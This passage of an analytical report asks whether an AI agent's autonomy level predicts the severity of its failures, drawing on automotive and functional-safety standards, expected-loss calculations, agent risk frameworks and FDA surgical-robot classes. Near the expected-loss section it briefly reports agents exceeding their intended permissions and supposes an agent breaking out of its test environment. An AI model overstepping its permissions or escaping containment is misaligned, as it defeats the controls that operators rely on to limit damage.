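ISO 26262 combines these classes using a lookup table that gives the same results as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. The example adds up to 10, so the hazard is level D. If the driver were attentive and could easily correct the steering (C1), the total would be 8, or level B, even though a crash would be just as deadly.

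An integrity level therefore grades risk, not severity alone. Becker and colleagues point out that even a hazard in the highest severity class can be rated A or QM if it is rare or easy to control. The severity class is a better predictor of severity, and it depends on factors such as the car's speed and what it hits.

They also graded five hazards at each level of driving automation:

| Hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, attentive driver | Level 2, inattentive driver | Levels 3 to 5 |
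|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too little | B | B | D | D |
| Steers too much | D | D | D | D |
| Switches off unexpectedly | B | B | D | D |
| Hands over control badly | B | B | D | D, if a person can take over |
| Interferes with other vehicle systems | B | B | D | D |

Automation matters here, because four of the hazards rise from grade B to grade D. But they rise within Level 2, when the driver stops paying attention, and the grades don't change after that. In one cited study, inattentive drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning. Other studies suggest that a driver's attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road. At 120 km/h, a car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds.

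When grading Level 4 and 5 cars, Becker and colleagues put them all in the worst class for controllability, because ISO 26262 had no clear guidance on it for such cars, some of which have no steering wheel. They also assumed the cars had no backup system that could take over the steering, since no rule required one. A Level 4 car with a good backup might deserve a lower grade.

Someone assessing an agent could ask questions similar to those in ISO 26262: how much damage the agent could do, how often it works where it could do that damage, and whether anyone could step in quickly enough. The standard itself doesn't apply to an agent that deletes the wrong table, and an electronic fault usually wouldn't be the cause of such a failure.

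### The role AI plays in a safety function

A *safety function* puts equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. An example is an emergency shutdown that closes the valves when gas leaks. ISO and IEC cover the use of AI in such functions in TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It contains an example scheme that sorts AI by "usage level":

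| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but only in a role such as diagnostics |
| B1 | A tool for developing the safety system, where the resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | A tool for developing the safety system, with no automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
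| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it can't affect it |

The scheme also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. At usage level D, engineers can use even Class III technology, because the safety function doesn't depend on it.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applied the scheme to ships that refuel with hydrogen. The AI estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown triggers automatically when hydrogen reaches about 4% of the air, enough to burn. The paper puts the AI at level D because the shutdown works regardless of the forecast.

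That grade is debatable, because TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the forecast is meant to help operators avoid a shutdown. But a hydrogen explosion would be equally severe at either level. The usage level describes how directly an AI error could weaken the protection against an explosion, which affects how likely an explosion is.

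Two German occupational-safety researchers similarly objected, in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, that the usage levels in a draft of TR 5469 took no account of the actual risk from the whole system and its application. The published levels still depend on the AI's role, so an AI that decides when to stop a conveyor belt carrying pillows and one that decides when to shut down a chemical reactor could both be at A1.

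TR 5469 treats the level of automation as one of several risk factors, which also include the complexity of the surroundings and the maturity of the technology. ISO and IEC warn that highly automated systems can behave in unexpected ways that are hard to detect and control, but also that human oversight can add risks. In their example, a driver who doesn't know about black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully.

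A successor, the TS 22440 series, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as joint work by ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee and an IEC subcommittee on functional safety. ISO lists all three parts as committee drafts, and Flehmig and colleagues described the series as still under development in October 2026.

According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page for the first part, engineers should use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards. The requirements cover AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The last is probably the most useful for agents. For example, a simple program that blocks the deletion of live records would protect a database whatever the agent decided, provided the agent couldn't get around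 it.

### Expected loss

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on such protective functions working correctly. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that analysts in this field could use measurements of an agent's behaviour, such as how often it takes unsafe actions, whether it asks for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. Combined with an estimate of the damage, measurements like these give an expected loss:

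expected loss = tasks × chance of a harmful action × chance that nobody catches it × loss

The table applies this formula to the three hypothetical agents from the comparison of scales. X can change a live customer database but needs approval for each command, Y is the same agent with approvals off, and Z only reads and summarises documents, unattended. All the figures are invented, and each agent does 1,000 tasks:

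| Agent | Chance of a harmful action, per task | Chance that nobody catches it | Loss each time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.002 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Y | 0.002 | 1 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Z | 0.02 | 1 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Y, confined to a copy of the database | 0.002 | 1 | $500 | $1,000 |

Z makes ten times as many harmful mistakes as Y but has 1/200 of the expected loss, because a bad summary does so little harm. Yet Y and Z have the same or nearly the same autonomy level on most of the scales. X has a lower level than Z on those scales but 100 times the expected loss.

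Approval changes the chance of catching a mistake, while permissions and reversibility determine how much a mistake costs. In this example, approval halves the expected loss, and confining Y to a copy cuts it by 99.5%. An engineer would have to catch 199 of every 200 harmful commands for approval alone to match that reduction. If the engineer caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, X's expected loss would be $172,800.

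Making deletions reversible can reduce the expected loss even if the agent keeps its access to the live database. If a reliable backup reduced the cost of a deletion from $100,000 to $5,000, mostly for lost working time, Y's expected loss would fall to $10,000 while its autonomy level stayed the same.

An average doesn't always show how bad a single failure would be. Z's $1,000 consists of about twenty losses of $50, which a company might barely notice. X's $100,000 comes from one large loss on average, but if the tasks are independent, there is a 37% chance that X will complete all 1,000 without a loss. Completing 1,000 tasks without a loss would therefore be weak evidence that X was safe.

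### When losses accumulate

A mistake can do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed, but the formula treats the loss from a mistake as fixed. Suppose an agent that manages an online shop sets the price of a product $5 too low, and the shop sells 40 an hour. If a manager checks the prices every hour, the shop loses at most $200. If nobody checks during a 60-hour weekend, it loses $12,000. The agent has the same permissions in both cases, so the lack of supervision makes this failure at least 60 times as severe.

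Liu and colleagues include this problem in their ARC scheme as "temporal coupling". An agent gets the lowest grade if its actions are isolated, a middle grade if they form a chain in which an error in one can affect the next, and the highest if it runs in a continuous feedback loop. The shop's agent might make matters worse by treating the extra sales as real demand and ordering too much stock.

This is the strongest reason to expect autonomy to affect severity as well as probability. However, the loss depends on how long the error continues, and autonomy is only a rough guide to that. An automatic alarm that stopped sales of the product after $1,000 of losses would end the error in five hours, even with the agent still running unattended. But a manager who approved the wrong price without noticing might not discover the error until Monday. Detection time and spending limits should therefore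 predict this kind of loss better than the autonomy level.

An agent may also go beyond its intended permissions, as Mitchell and colleagues fear and as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so the loss in the formula should include damage to anything the agent could plausibly reach. For an agent that could break out of its test environment, a $500 estimate based on a copied database would be far too low.

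### Schemes that combine autonomy with other factors

Three frameworks from 2026 consider autonomy together with permissions and possible damage: Singapore's framework (January), a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley (February), and ARC, by researchers at the Responsible AI Institute (July).

Several of ARC's twelve dimensions bear directly on severity, such as what an agent can do, how many people a failure would affect, and whether anyone could undo it. But a top grade on any one dimension puts the agent in the high-risk category. X would be high risk because it works with vital customer data, and Z because nobody watches it. Y would be high risk for both reasons, and would still be high risk if it worked only on a copy of the data. ARC would therefore put all the agents in the table in the same category, although their expected losses differ by a factor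 of up to 200.

Liu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. This is sensible for a dangerous permission, but less so for a lack of supervision, which may do little harm if the agent can't change anything. The high-risk category can also require outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and even approval by the company's board, which seems excessive for many document summarisers.

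The grades also depend on careful scoring. In ARC's example, a purchasing agent gets the lowest grade for what it can do, a grade meant for "read-only or advisory" agents, although Liu and colleagues describe purchasing agents as making payments. If the agent were scored as having full authority to carry out transactions, it would get the top grade and move from medium to high risk.

Singapore's framework separates the factors more clearly, because it counts autonomy towards likelihood, not impact. X and Y would have a high impact because they can change important data. Z would have a lower impact unless the documents were sensitive. The framework doesn't give a formula for combining these factors into a single grade, so companies have to judge how much each one matters.

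PPC Land (2026) describes the Berkeley profile, which has six autonomy levels, from L0, where a human directly controls the agent, to L5, where the user only observes. The profile recommends more oversight at L4 and L5, including emergency shutdown, detailed logs and controls on permissions. Other recommendations depend on what an agent can do. For instance, companies should give agents only the access they need, and use real-time failure detection particularly for powerful agents that take high-stakes, irreversible actions.

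| Framework | How autonomy counts | Result for X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | The top level alone makes an agent high risk | All three are high risk |
| Singapore | It affects likelihood | X and Y have a higher impact than Z |
| Berkeley | Levels 4 and 5 call for extra oversight | Y and Z need it because of their level; X may need it because of what it can do |

There appears to be no published test of whether any of the three predicts actual losses. ARC's example scores are only illustrative. Singapore's case studies describe how companies manage their agents, but do not compare the framework's factors with records of harm. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile acknowledges that current risk assessment methods are immature. The case for these frameworks over a plain autonomy level is therefore only that they include factors that can affect the size of a loss.

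A company can also choose the autonomy level after assessing the possible damage. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes this for agents in cybersecurity teams. The company sets a level for each kind of action based on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox by itself, but a person might have to approve deletions because one wrong deletion could permanently destroy a legitimate message. As with Dayos's IT requests, the most severe failures would then tend to come from the least autonomous work.

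### Surgical robots

Medical regulators already sort devices into risk classes, so surgical robots offer a way to check whether an official risk class follows autonomy. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records and identified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They graded each robot on a five-level scale:

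| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Produces a plan for the individual patient | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Works with still more autonomy | 0 | – |

All 49 robots are in Class II, the moderate-risk class, so the class doesn't rise with the autonomy level. This evidence is limited because Lee and colleagues didn't search the database for premarket approval, the route for high-risk Class III devices. However, they also report that the FDA regulates all surgical robots as Class II.

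Precedent may be the main reason. In 1993 the FDA cleared a surgical robot for the first time and put it in Class II. Manufacturers obtained clearance for 44 of the 49 robots by showing that each was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, so a robot's class may reflect its predecessors more than its own risk.

Clinical testing seems more common at higher autonomy levels, since six of the seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 had clinical data, compared with 31% of those at Level 1. But seven robots are too few to establish a pattern, and more testing doesn't show that the robots are more dangerous.

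Lee and colleagues conclude that autonomy levels can't fully classify risk because risk depends on the procedure. One of the three Level 3 robots in their review harvests hair follicles for transplants, while all the robots for chest surgery are at Level 1. A mistake in harvesting hair might leave a scar, but a mistake in chest surgery could kill the patient. The review didn't count injuries, so it can't show how often either outcome occurs.

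Future robots at Levels 4 and 5 might go into Class III, which would make the risk class depend on the level. Manufacturers would then have a strong interest in how assessors assigned the levels. In robotic bone milling, the surgeon approves a plan and supervises while the robot cuts. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts this at Level 4, but Lee and colleagues put a robot that works this way at Level 3. If Level 4 robots went into Class III, that disagreement could determine whether the manufacturer had to go through the FDA's strictest approval process.
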